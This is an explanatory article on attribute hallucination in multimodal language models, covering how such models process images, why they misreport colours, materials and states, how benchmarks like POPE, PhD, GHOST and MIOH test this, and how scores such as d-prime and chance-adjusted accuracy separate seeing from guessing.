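# Hallucination of visual attributes by multimodal language models

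## What is attribute hallucination, and how does a language model read an image?

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Attribute hallucination is an error in which such a model correctly names an object in an image but reports a property, such as a colour, material or state, that the object does not have. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) gives a typical case, in which the model recognises a jacket but calls it leather when it is denim.

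The usual tests for hallucination would miss the error in this answer, because many of them check only whether an object is present. A model that answers "yes" to "Is there a jacket in the image?" is correct. Tests of captions can have the same gap. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, scores a caption by extracting its nouns, keeping those that name objects, and checking them against a list of what annotators found in the picture. "A man in a leather jacket" yields "man" and "jacket". Both are on the list, so the caption counts as free of hallucination, even though someone searching a shop's stock for a denim jacket needs the material to be right.

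### Objects, attributes and relations

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides these errors into false objects, false attributes and false relations. A false object is something the picture does not contain, such as a bench in a photograph without one. *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the other two with a green apple on a table. A model reports a false attribute if it calls the apple red, and a false relation if it describes the apple as floating in the air.

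An error counts as attribute hallucination only if the model gets the object right. Calling the apple a pear is a mistake about the object, and leaving out its colour is an omission. The description is judged against the picture, so calling this apple red is an error even though many apples are red. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes faithfulness to the input from factuality, which is agreement with established knowledge.

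Researchers disagree about what counts as an attribute. Bai and colleagues include number and action, so describing two dogs as "three dogs" would be an attribute hallucination. Wang and colleagues also include both in AMBER, which groups colour and shape under "state". Chen and colleagues classify number at the object level and keep colour, shape, posture and direction as attributes. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) has a much narrower category, covering only attributes that a model assigns to the wrong object.

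An "attribute" score may include counting on one benchmark but not on another, so the labels matter when comparing scores. Counting and recognising actions are also somewhat different skills from recognising a surface. From here on, "attribute" therefore means colour, material or state (an object's condition, such as open or wet).

### From the photograph to the first answer token

Most multimodal language models with published designs have three parts. The vision encoder, a neural network, turns an image into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers. The projector, a set of layers, converts these vectors into inputs the language model can use. The language model then produces the answer.

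*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small open model reads an image. Software first resizes the photograph so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. The vision encoder then divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a feature vector for each. A photograph of 448 by 448 pixels gives 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 patches. The projector pools each block of two by two patches into a single vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The photograph enters the language model as 256 vectors, one for each square of 28 by 28 pixels.

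Whatever distinguishes denim from leather in the photograph, perhaps the weave or the way the surface reflects light, has to be preserved in the vectors' numbers, because no vector is labeled "denim". A jacket 84 pixels wide and 112 pixels tall covers only about twelve of the 256 squares, although the encoder also mixes information between patches, so vectors outside the jacket may carry information about it too.

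The language model receives the image vectors together with the question, which it handles as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the arrangement as

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

where x is the image, q the question and a the answer. Z stands for the projected image vectors, emb(q) for the vectors of the question's tokens, and f for the language model. The square brackets simply join the two sequences end to end. The language model processes the image vectors exactly as if they were words. The parts can differ enormously in size: in one system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion.

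Designs vary. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model, providing a second route for fine visual detail. Some models have no separate vision encoder and feed patches almost directly into the main network. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a broader shift from late fusion, which joins an encoder to an already trained language model, towards early fusion, which includes images from the start of training.

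Whatever the design, the answer comes out one token at a time. Suppose the question is "Is the jacket leather? Answer yes or no." At the last position of the input, the language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A standard formula (the softmax) turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. For this question only two of the logits matter much, and Zhang and colleagues work with the difference between them:

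δ = logit(yes) − logit(no)

If the model always outputs the highest-scoring token, it answers "yes" when δ is positive and "no" when δ is negative. (Each word can appear with or without a capital letter, so Zhang and colleagues use the higher-scoring form.) A negative query asks about an absent attribute, so the right answer is "no". For the denim jacket, the question about leather is a negative query, and the model hallucinates when "yes" scores higher.

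The answer does not show how large the gap between the logits was. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 12.3 and "no" has 12.0. The difference of 0.3 gives "yes" about 57% of the probability that the two words share. If the system always picks the most probable token, it answers "yes", just as it would if the difference were 10. If it instead samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it would answer "no" in roughly 43 of 100 attempts.

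Some models, including the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, write out reasoning before they answer yes or no, so the answer depends on that reasoning text as well as on the image. In a free description, the model instead chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. After the words "a man in a", for example, the scores of the tokens "denim" and "leather" depend on the image vectors, the prompt and the words already written.

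### How the parts learn to work together

The language model usually begins as a text-only model. It learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text, so it already encodes a good deal about what jackets and strawberries are usually like before it receives any images. Shapourian and colleagues list four further stages, in their typical order, for adding vision.

Image-text pretraining comes first and produces the vision encoder. A common method, made popular by the model CLIP, trains on large numbers of captioned images. It moves the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and moves the vectors of mismatched images and captions further apart.

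The next stage is projector alignment. The encoder and the language model usually stay fixed while the projector learns from captioned images, with the objective of predicting the caption's next token. If a caption says "man in jacket" without mentioning the cloth, that example does little to directly train the projector to preserve information about the cloth. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) and many other papers call this stage "pre-training", so the word can refer to either of the first two stages.

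Instruction tuning follows pretraining and trains the model on questions or instructions paired with desired answers. Developers often update all three parts together at this stage. The examples include questions a user might ask about a picture, and they teach the model what an answer should contain and what form it should take.

Preference or reinforcement training comes last. In preference training, people or another model choose the better of two answers, and training makes the preferred one more likely. One version first trains a separate reward model to predict these choices. Direct preference optimisation learns from the pairs without a reward model. In reinforcement training more generally, the model generates answers and receives a score for each, often from an automatic check against a known solution.

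Real training runs depart from this outline. The Qwen team aligned the projector of Qwen3-VL on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all the parts together on about 2.1 trillion, before instruction tuning on roughly 1.2 million examples. In the reinforcement learning stage, the team included tasks such as counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures, to correct false expectations from earlier training. Shapourian and colleagues stopped after instruction tuning. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector throughout, even during reinforcement learning. Two models with the same three parts can therefore be trained very differently, and some of those differences affect how often false attributes appear.

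### Four routes to a wrong attribute

The answer "leather" does not show how the model arrived at it. A model can get an attribute wrong in at least four ways, which require different remedies.

**Poor visual evidence** can lead a model to describe a cardboard surface as paper, another of the errors that Zhang and colleagues mention. The two materials can look much alike, particularly in a small or badly lit part of a photograph, so the image itself may not show which one it is. Or the image may be clear enough, but the encoder or projector loses the relevant detail, or the language model fails to turn it into the right score. In all these cases, the signal that reaches the final choice is too weak or favors the wrong answer.

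A model shown a picture of a blue strawberry may call it red. Text overwhelmingly describes strawberries as red, which gives the model a language prior, meaning what it would expect to be true from the words alone, without the image. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduced a set of recoloured pictures that deliberately create this conflict between image and prior. The question has to be precise, because "red" is a hallucination if the model is asked what colour the strawberry in the picture is, but correct if it is asked what colour strawberries usually are, even with a blue strawberry in view. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) separates these two questions.

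Zhang and colleagues show how visual evidence and expectation combine in a yes/no answer. With I for the image and q for the question, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(yes | I, q) / P(no | I, q)] = log [P(I | yes, q) / P(I | no, q)] + log [P(yes | q) / P(no | q)]

The left side is the model's overall leaning towards yes. The first term on the right is the image's contribution, which measures how much better the picture fits a yes than a no. The second is the language prior. Even a mild prior decides the answer when the image contributes almost nothing, and a strong enough prior can outweigh an image that clearly supports the opposite answer. To estimate the prior, Zhang and colleagues ask the same question with a uniform grey square in place of the photograph and again subtract the "no" logit from the "yes" logit. This is an approximation, because a grey square is still an image, but it provides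 a measurable quantity on which the two explanations differ.

**Acceptance of a false claim in the question.** Suppose a photograph shows a car with a chrome bumper, and a user asks what is standing next to the car with the yellow bumper. A model that only names the neighbouring object has accepted the claim that the bumper is yellow. A good answer would point out that the bumper is chrome. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses "what" questions of this type, which describe an object with one wrong attribute and then ask about something else. Because the user supplies the false attribute, the error can occur even when the image is clear and the model has no general belief about bumpers. Yes-bias is a related but cruder tendency to answer yes whatever the image shows and whatever the question claims.

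**Attribute misbinding** means assigning an attribute that is in the image to the wrong object. Suppose an image shows three cars in a row, with a red one on the left and a white one in the middle. A model that answers yes to "Is the middle car red?" has assigned the left car's colour to the middle car. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) explain in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that avoiding this error takes more than detecting features, because a red square with a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a blue square with a red circle. People make the same kind of mistake when attention fails, and psychologists call the results illusory conjunctions.

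Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a rule for sorting wrong answers about groups of similar objects in *InstaBind-Lite*. They count an error as misbinding if the model gives the target object an attribute that belongs to another member of the group, and as an "out-of-set" hallucination if no member of the group has that attribute. The rule is easy to apply, but it classifies the answer, not the process that produced it. If a model extracts nothing useful from the picture and guesses "red" for a white car, the error still counts as misbinding when another car in the group is red.

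## How do yes/no and multiple-choice tests ask about absent attributes?

A polling test asks a model short questions about a picture and compares its answers with labels that people gave the picture beforehand. The format spread through POPE, a 2023 benchmark that covers only objects. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) describes the usual version of POPE as 500 photographs from the COCO dataset with six questions about each, all of the form "Is there a dog in the image?" Three of the six questions name objects that are present and three name absent ones, so a model that always answers yes gets only half right.

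### From a label to a pair of questions

Attribute tests work in much the same way, except that the object is there and only its property is in doubt. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *PhD*, build their colour questions in five steps:

1. They take an object whose colour annotators have already recorded, such as a black motorcycle.
2. They turn the label into a question whose answer is yes: "Is the motorcycle in the image black?"
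3. From a list of 35 colours they strike out black and any synonyms, then choose one of the others, in this case red.
4. They put that colour into the same sentence, which gives a negative query: "Is the motorcycle in the image red?"
5. They ask the model both questions and check whether the first word of each answer matches the label.

Neither question is very useful alone. A model may say yes to "black" because of a bias toward answering yes, and a model that says no to "red" may answer no to everything. ChatGPT writes most of the questions, and people check them. The same procedure works for materials and shapes, and Liu and colleagues used it to produce 7,994 attribute questions about ordinary photographs.

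### Which absent attribute to ask about

Test designers have the most freedom in the third step, when they choose which absent attribute to ask about. If the image shows a black motorcycle in front of a red bus, "red" and "purple" are both wrong for the motorcycle, but "red" is much more likely to mislead a model.

For AMBER (2023), Wang and colleagues had annotators pair each true attribute with a false one to use in questions, such as "closed" for an open book. On questions about state (including colour and shape), the early open model LLaVA-1.5 rejected only 44% of the absent attributes. GPT-4V, the strongest model in the comparison, rejected 89%, but 27% of its "no" answers were about attributes that the object did have.

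Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, replaced the annotators with rules. They drew the absent attribute at random, took one that is frequent in the dataset, took one that often occurs together with the true labels, or borrowed one from another object in the same picture. With the last rule, a picture of a road sign in front of a green tree leads to the question of whether the sign is green. They tried the rules on three early models, whose accuracy on attribute questions (in percent) was:

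| Source of the absent attribute | mPLUG-Owl | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 57.2 | 66.6 | 72.2 |
| Frequent in the dataset | 66.3 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Often occurs with the true labels | 57.5 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| Another object in the picture | 57.1 | 64.8 | 64.1 |

Pham and Schott call the borrowed attributes the hardest. That clearly holds for InstructBLIP, which scored eight points lower on them than on random attributes. For the other two models, borrowed attributes were about as hard as those in at least one other row. Surprisingly, frequent attributes were no harder than random ones, and for two models they were much easier. Perhaps common colours such as black and white are easy to tell apart, while a randomly drawn attribute is sometimes nearly correct, such as "tan" for a beige wall.

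LLaVA and InstructBLIP did roughly 10 points better on questions about whether an object was present than on attribute questions (the difference ranged from 8 to 14). This gap does not measure attribute hallucination alone, because accuracy also falls when a model denies a true attribute. InstructBLIP answered yes to only 37% of the attribute questions in the random condition. Since about half of the questions were negative queries, its figures imply that it accepted roughly 15% of the absent attributes and denied about 41% of the true ones. With borrowed attributes, it accepted about 25% of the absent ones. Borrowing therefore produces more hallucinations in this model, but denying true attributes still accounts for more of its errors. mPLUG-Owl had the opposite problem on object questions. It answered yes to more than 90% of them, which kept its object score close to 50% and slightly below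 its attribute score.

Liu and colleagues look for the false attribute that best fits each picture. They use CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to score how closely the photograph matches "green motorcycle", "red motorcycle" and so on, and keep the absent colour with the highest score. A prominent red bus can raise the score for "red motorcycle" even though no red motorcycle is present. People then check the choice, because the highest-scoring colour is sometimes the true one.

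*Supplementary for GHOST*, by VS, Chang and colleagues, takes a third approach, based on which words often occur together in datasets like those used for training. For each object, it uses one true and three false statements about an attribute. In the printed examples, some false statements are much easier to reject than others. For a man who is upside down, the false attributes are "cooked", "ripe" and "sleeping", and all eight models shown rejected all three. For a plate labelled "decorative", one of the false attributes is "simple", and seven of the eight models accepted it, though both items count equally in an attribute score.

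### Adding text and more pictures

A test can make a question harder without changing the absent attribute. PhD, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, combines five tasks (objects, attributes, sentiment, position and counting) with four modes of questioning. In the base mode, the model receives only a photograph and a question. The second mode adds a loosely related passage before the question, such as a general claim that red motorcycles often zip through the streets. The third uses a passage that directly contradicts the photograph. The fourth has no passage but replaces the photograph with a generated image that defies common sense, such as a car with square wheels. Prompts with a passage also include an instruction to follow the image if the two conflict.

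Liu and colleagues score each mode with an index from 0 to 1, which is high only if a model does well on both the yes questions and the no questions. On attributes, the open model Qwen-VL scored 0.79 in the base mode, 0.42 with a loosely misleading passage and 0.18 with a contradictory one. The larger version of LLaVA-1.6 fell from 0.66 to 0.41 and 0.15. The photographs and questions were the same in all three modes, so the drop came from a sentence or two of added text, even though the models had been told to trust the picture. Scores on the strange images were much closer to the base mode (0.76 and 0.63), but that comparison is looser because those images show different objects and come with different questions.

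The supplement to *PhD* adds stronger models and averages their results over the four modes. GPT-4o scored 0.86 on attributes and 0.87 on objects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.81 and 0.86, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.66 and 0.86. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.25 on attributes because it rejected only 17% of the absent ones. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but their results suggest that the 10-point gap between objects and attributes in H-POPE is not constant across models. The gap was 1 point for GPT-4o and 20 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

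More recent models appear in a test that uses several pictures at once. Min, Kim and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, tested 29 models for CVPR 2026. Their benchmark, MIOH, has 3,484 multiple-choice questions about existence, counting, attributes and position. The questions follow three patterns:

- Comprehensive questions cover the whole set, such as "Is a 'dark grey bowl' present in any of these images?"
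- Comparative questions ask for a difference, such as which of several items ("red scarf", "light green box") is in the first image but not in the second.
- Selective questions ask which image contains a given combination of attribute and object.

Min and colleagues then apply three kinds of pressure. They use pictures in which the item is absent but plausible, pictures in which it is present but small or partly hidden, and larger sets of pictures. Accuracy on the attribute questions, in percent, was:

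| Condition | Average of all models | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 37.5 | 65.8 | 62.9 |
| Absent but plausible | 32.9 | 62.4 | 57.1 |
| Present but small or partly hidden | 31.3 | 57.0 | 64.3 |
| Eight images | 26.9 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| Overall | 32.4 | 57.8 | 57.9 |

On existence questions, GPT-5 scored 78.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.4%. Both 2025 models had a gap of about 20 points between objects and attributes. The number of pictures lowered their scores more than plausible traps did. Selective attribute questions were especially hard, and the average score across all models was 26.7%. Selective questions typically offer four images and "None of the above", so blind guessing would score about 20%.

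These scores measure attribute hallucination less directly than the benchmark's name suggests, because a model may correctly identify one of eight scarves as red but fail to link it to the right image. Min and colleagues tested this possibility for existence questions by comparing answers to a single question about the whole set of images with the combined answers to separate questions about each image. The separate questions gave clearly better results for the models they compared. They did not run the comparison for attributes, so the share of the 42% error rate that comes from misperceived colours and materials remains unknown.

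### When the answer key is wrong

All of these tests treat the annotators' labels as the truth. To check POPE's labels, Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 photographs and agree on each answer. Of the questions with an official answer of "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, a scooter was labeled as a motorcycle, and a teddy bear counted as a bear in some pictures but not in others. Of the "no" questions, 1.7% had the wrong answer and 4.3% were ambiguous.

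Errors on this scale hurt some models more than others. Wrong "yes" labels penalise a model that correctly answers no. InternVL2.5-78B, which answered yes to 44% of the original questions, seemed to miss 254 of the 1,500 objects. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and dropped the ambiguous questions, it missed only 78 and rose from 12th to 2nd among 17 models on POPE's main score. The smaller InternVL2.5-26B, which answered yes to 54% of the questions, fell from 1st to 10th. It still answered yes about more than 200 absent objects, over three times as many as the larger model, and could no longer make up for these errors with a lead in finding the objects that were present.

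The re-labelling also reveals a problem with hard negatives. When POPE picks the absent object at random, only 1.6% of the "no" labels are wrong or ambiguous, but this rises to 9.5% when it picks objects that usually occur alongside those in the picture. Such objects are more likely to be there after all, perhaps behind a window or at the edge of the frame. Ranking absent colours by how well they match the photograph carries the same risk, which is why the manual check in PhD matters.

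Later work has started to use the corrections. *Mask What Matters* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce object hallucination, uses the corrected labels for the COCO part of POPE. But its colour questions come from MME, another yes/no benchmark, which the re-labelling does not cover.

### Why attribute labels are harder to settle

POPE can treat an unlabelled object as absent because COCO's annotators looked for all 80 of its object types in every picture. Annotators can't check for every possible attribute in the same way. A table may be wooden, brown, round, scratched and wet, and an annotator who writes only "wooden" has not ruled out the rest. A missing annotation can therefore produce a question whose answer is wrongly marked "no", unless the attributes exclude each other. For this reason Pham and Schott use only colour, material and shape. VS and colleagues have people delete synonyms,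 such as "luminous" where the label is "bright", but this doesn't remove other attributes that also apply to the object. A decorative plate can also be fairly simple, so the seven models that accepted "simple" may not have hallucinated.

Even attributes of a single type can overlap. One fence in H-POPE is labeled both "iron" and "metal". When asked whether it was iron, a model replied, "No, the fence in the image is made of metal." This counts as an error, although the model correctly identified the material in more general terms. Objects made of several materials cause a similar problem. GHOST includes a knife whose material is "stainless steel", with "plastic" among the false options. If a steel knife had a plastic handle, both answers would be defensible. MIOH takes its attribute labels from PACO, a dataset that also records attributes of an object's parts, so annotators can at least describe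 the blade and handle separately.

**Borderline colours** have no such remedy. The supplement to the *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* shows GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failing to confirm that every image in a set contains a dark grey bowl. Min and colleagues attribute this to objects that are visually ambiguous or partly hidden. They may well be right, but a model would give the same answer if it detected every bowl clearly but classified one as medium grey. States also vary by degree. A door can be half open, and annotators can disagree about whether a table is clean.

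Nine volunteers checked 200 attribute questions from PhD and judged 94% to be good, with a correct label and a suitable level of challenge. Object questions did about as well, at 95%. In MIOH, three annotators reviewed each of more than 26,000 questions, and about 20,000 were kept. The annotators had the most trouble with position and counting, not attributes. Careful selection can apparently keep bad attribute labels to a few percent. Errors at that rate hardly affect the score of a model that accepts half of all absent attributes, but they can easily reverse the order of two models that accept 3% and 5%.

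Selecting pictures for reliable labels can make a test easier, however, because those pictures are often the ones a model is least likely to get wrong. Wang and colleagues discarded pictures that were too hard to annotate, and AMBER's images ended up simple. An object detector found an average of 2.3 objects per image, compared with 10.6 in PhD.

### What the two formats can reveal

A yes/no question shows whether a model accepts one particular false attribute, but not what the model would have said unprompted. A model that answers no to "Is the jacket leather?" might otherwise have described the jacket as denim or suede, or not mentioned a material. The fence answer was more informative because it included a reason, but automatic scoring usually checks only the yes or no.

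Multiple-choice tests show which wrong answers a model picks, and a model can't do well on them by always saying yes. But they can hide a hallucination because the model must choose only one option. Suppose a model, asked about each material separately, gives a 90% probability to "yes, it is denim" and 60% to "yes, it is leather". Offered both materials, it would probably choose denim, the correct answer, although it would have accepted leather in a yes/no test.

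GHOST catches such cases because the model judges each statement separately. For example, LLaVA-1.5-13B agreed that one monitor was black, that it was black and white, that it was light and that it was silver. The full benchmark, presented at WACV 2026, has four statements about each object for each of three categories (existence, attributes and relations), or about 38,000 statements on 765 images. According to the GHOST project page, all 20 models scored highest on existence and lowest on relations. GPT-4o, the best overall, scored 82.2 on existence, 68.9 on attributes and 56.0 on relations.

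GHOST has three false statements for every true one, so a model that always answers "false" still scores 46.7, even though the scale penalises the first mistake in each group of four most heavily. VS and colleagues also ran some models without the images. Phi-3.5-Vision scored 47.9 on attributes without them and 52.2 with them, so the images added very little to its score.

Multiple-choice tests need an answer for cases in which none of the listed options is correct. If the choices for a linen jacket are leather, denim and wool, every choice is wrong. Min and colleagues therefore include "None of the above" in many questions, but models do not always use it. When asked which image shows a cow behind a dog, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each picked an image, although none was correct. Other questions offer "I don't know". Plain accuracy counts that answer as the same mistake as missing a bowl that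 is present or reporting one that is absent, although only reporting an absent bowl is a hallucination.

In both formats, the designer chooses the attribute and asks directly whether it is present. Neither format covers questions that assume a false attribute, like the one about the yellow bumper in FINER, or shows which attributes a model mentions unprompted. AMBER's caption test leaves out attributes because Wang and colleagues could not count on models to describe them well enough to score.

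## How can a score separate seeing from guessing?

Accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, depends on both what the model can see and how readily it answers yes. Two imaginary models, A and B, each answer 100 negative queries and 100 positive ones, which ask about an attribute that the object has.

| Query and answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive query, "yes" (a hit) | 85 | 65 |
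| Positive query, "no" (a miss) | 15 | 35 |
| Negative query, "yes" (a false alarm) | 35 | 15 |
| Negative query, "no" (a correct rejection) | 65 | 85 |

Both models answer 150 of the 200 queries (75%) correctly, but model A invents 35 attributes and model B only 15. If a shop used model A to search for leather jackets, it would find 85% of them, but the results would also include 35% of the jackets made of other materials. Model B would miss more of the leather jackets but return far fewer jackets that aren't leather.

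Models A and B tie only because the test has equal numbers of positive and negative queries. If their accuracy on each type stayed the same but the test had 50 positive and 150 negative queries, A would score 70% and B 80%. With 150 positive and 50 negative queries, the scores would swap.

### Hit rate, false positive rate and yes-bias

A model's hit rate is the share of positive queries to which it answers yes (0.85 for A and 0.65 for B). Its false positive rate is the share of negative queries to which it answers yes (0.35 for A and 0.15 for B). The false positive rate measures attribute hallucination more directly, and Zhang and colleagues make it their main score because it isolates wrong yes answers. But it means little without the hit rate, because a model that always answers no has a false positive rate of zero.

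Some papers print neither rate. They give accuracy and the overall share of "yes" answers, which He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, call "yes bias". On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative queries, an unbiased model should be near 50%. A answers yes to 60% of the queries and B to 40%. For a balanced test, these two published numbers are enough to work out the missing rates:

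hit rate = yes share + accuracy − 0.5

false positive rate = yes share − accuracy + 0.5

On He and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar accuracy (85.6% and 83.3%), but how often each model answers "yes" implies false positive rates of about 20% and 29%.

### Correcting for chance

Guessing also raises accuracy, by an amount that depends on the number of options. Chance-adjusted accuracy rescales the result so that guessing scores zero and perfect answering scores one:

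chance-adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Blind guessing gets 25% of four-choice questions right, so an accuracy of 70%, adjusted for guessing, is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. This could mean that the model identified the answer to 60% of the questions and guessed on the other 40%, getting a quarter of those right for the remaining 10 points. But a model may also be able to narrow down the options without identifying the answer. One that always rules out two of the four options and guesses between the other two would average 50% accuracy, for an adjusted score of 0.33.

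Correcting for chance can make a modest score look very small. The 26.7% average on Min and colleagues' selective attribute questions, where chance is 20%, becomes about 0.08.

"Adjusted accuracy" has no single agreed meaning. Papers use several longer names for related formulas, which give different results when questions differ in their number of options. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *SITE*, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, define "chance-adjusted accuracy" as a ratio of totals:

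(ΣXᵢ − Σ1/nᵢ) / (N − Σ1/nᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, nᵢ is the number of options in question i, and Xᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand audiovisual art, has a score of the same name that adjusts each question first and then takes the average:

(1/N) Σ [(Xᵢ − 1/nᵢ) / (1 − 1/nᵢ)]

Suppose a model answers 20 questions, ten with two options and ten with four, and gets 15 right. The ratio of totals is 0.60 whichever questions it missed. The average is 0.67 if all five errors were on four-choice questions and 0.50 if they were all on two-choice questions, because a wrong answer subtracts a third of a point on a four-choice question and a full point on a two-choice question.

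*STEER-ME* (2025), a text-only benchmark of economic reasoning, calculates "normalized accuracy" using the same points for each question: one for a right answer and −1/(nᵢ − 1) for a wrong one. But its printed formula adds up the points without dividing by the number of questions, N, so 70 right answers to 100 four-choice questions give 60, not 0.60. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, multiplies the adjusted score for two-choice questions by 100 and calls the result a "normalized score". Comparing such scores therefore requires knowing their formulas.

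A model that guesses on two-choice questions can also score slightly above or below 50% by luck, so *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* marks a band around 50% within which a score is not significantly different from guessing. The standard error of a guesser's accuracy over N such questions is √(0.25/N). With 200 questions, the usual 95% band runs from about 43% to 57%.

None of these versions can separate A from B. Chance is 0.5 for both, so both get (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.50. On a balanced yes/no test, the adjusted score is the hit rate minus the false positive rate. A model that always answers yes gets 1 − 1 = 0. A model that guesses yes with any fixed probability also gets 0 on average, because it says yes equally often whether the correct answer is yes or no.

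### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal-detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separately measures how well an observer distinguishes two cases and how much evidence the observer needs before answering yes. A model can be treated as reducing each picture and question to a single amount of evidence for "yes", and answering yes when this amount passes a threshold. The logit difference δ can serve as this amount, with the threshold at zero. Positive queries produce more evidence on average than negative ones, but the amounts for the two groups overlap.

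Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in units of the groups' spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual estimates, which assume that both groups follow normal curves with the same spread:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

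c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F the false positive rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.35) is −0.385. For model A this gives

d′ = 1.036 + 0.385 ≈ 1.42

c = −½ (1.036 − 0.385) ≈ −0.33

For model B, z(0.65) is 0.385 and z(0.15) is −1.036, so d′ is again about 1.42 and c is +0.33. By this measure, the two models distinguish present from absent attributes equally well, but A answers yes on weaker evidence.

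Raising A's threshold by 0.65 would give it the same hit rate and false positive rate as B. Halfway through that increase, where c is zero, the model would have a hit rate of 76%, a false positive rate of 24% and an accuracy of 76%. The false positive rate can therefore fall from 35% to 15% while accuracy hardly changes.

Dong and colleagues found a real pair of this kind among text-only models that had to decide whether a request needed a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on requests that needed the tool and the accuracy on requests that didn't) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most requests, including many where it should not have.

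Developers can also shift the criterion alone. Dong and colleagues added a fixed direction to a model's internal activations, then trained four models to imitate their own altered copies. The criterion shifted without a significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready to act. These experiments did not involve pictures, but they suggest a check on any proposed cure for attribute hallucination. If the false positive rate falls and d′ stays the same, the model has become more cautious without seeing any better.

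The criterion depends on the mix of examples in a benchmark, so Dong and colleagues warn against comparing it across benchmarks. It also reflects any preference for a particular answer word. To measure that preference, they reversed their questions so that "no" became the answer in favour of acting, as in "Is using the tool a mistake?" A preference for "no" makes a model look more cautious on the original question and less cautious on the reversed one. In 4 of the 16 models they tested, this preference explained most or all of the apparent caution.

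Neither formula works when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, so a model that always answers yes has no defined d′ or c. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts. On the 200 queries above, this gives the always-yes model a d′ of 0 and a criterion of about −2.6. A random guesser that answers yes with probability p has H = F = p on average, so its d′ is 0 and its criterion is −z(p), which is also 0 when p = 0.5.

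### Scores that require both answers to be right

Benchmark designers often prefer a single number that drops when a model leans heavily towards one answer. The index used in PhD, by Liu and colleagues, is the harmonic mean of two recalls. Yes-recall is the hit rate, and no-recall is the share of negative queries that the model correctly answers with "no", or 1 minus the false positive rate:

PhD index = 2 × yes-recall × no-recall / (yes-recall + no-recall)

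A model that always answers yes has a recall of 1 on questions whose correct answer is yes and 0 on those whose correct answer is no, so its index is 0. LLaVA-1.1, an early open model, came close to this pattern in the 2024 results, with average recalls of 0.98 and 0.07 on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy was a little over 50%, but its index was 0.13.

If a model guesses yes at random with probability p, its recalls are p and 1 − p on average. These add up to 1, so the index is about 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 0.18 for a model that guesses yes 90% of the time. A model can therefore score 0.5 without using the image, and a model that gets some information from the image can score lower. LLaVA-1.5 had recalls of 0.95 and 0.30 and an index of only 0.44, although its accuracy of about 63% was better than a coin toss would achieve.

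The index treats both recalls alike, so it cannot show the direction of a bias. A, with recalls of 0.85 and 0.65, and B, with recalls of 0.65 and 0.85, both score 0.74.

**Pair accuracy** gives credit only when a model gets both of two matched questions right. *MME* (2023) asks two questions about each picture, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, and reports the share of pictures with two right answers as "accuracy+". A model that always answers yes gets an accuracy+ of zero, and one that guesses yes with probability p gets both questions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. MME then adds accuracy and accuracy+, both in percent, so guessing still earns some credit. Always answering yes earns 50 points out of 200, and tossing a coin earns about 75.

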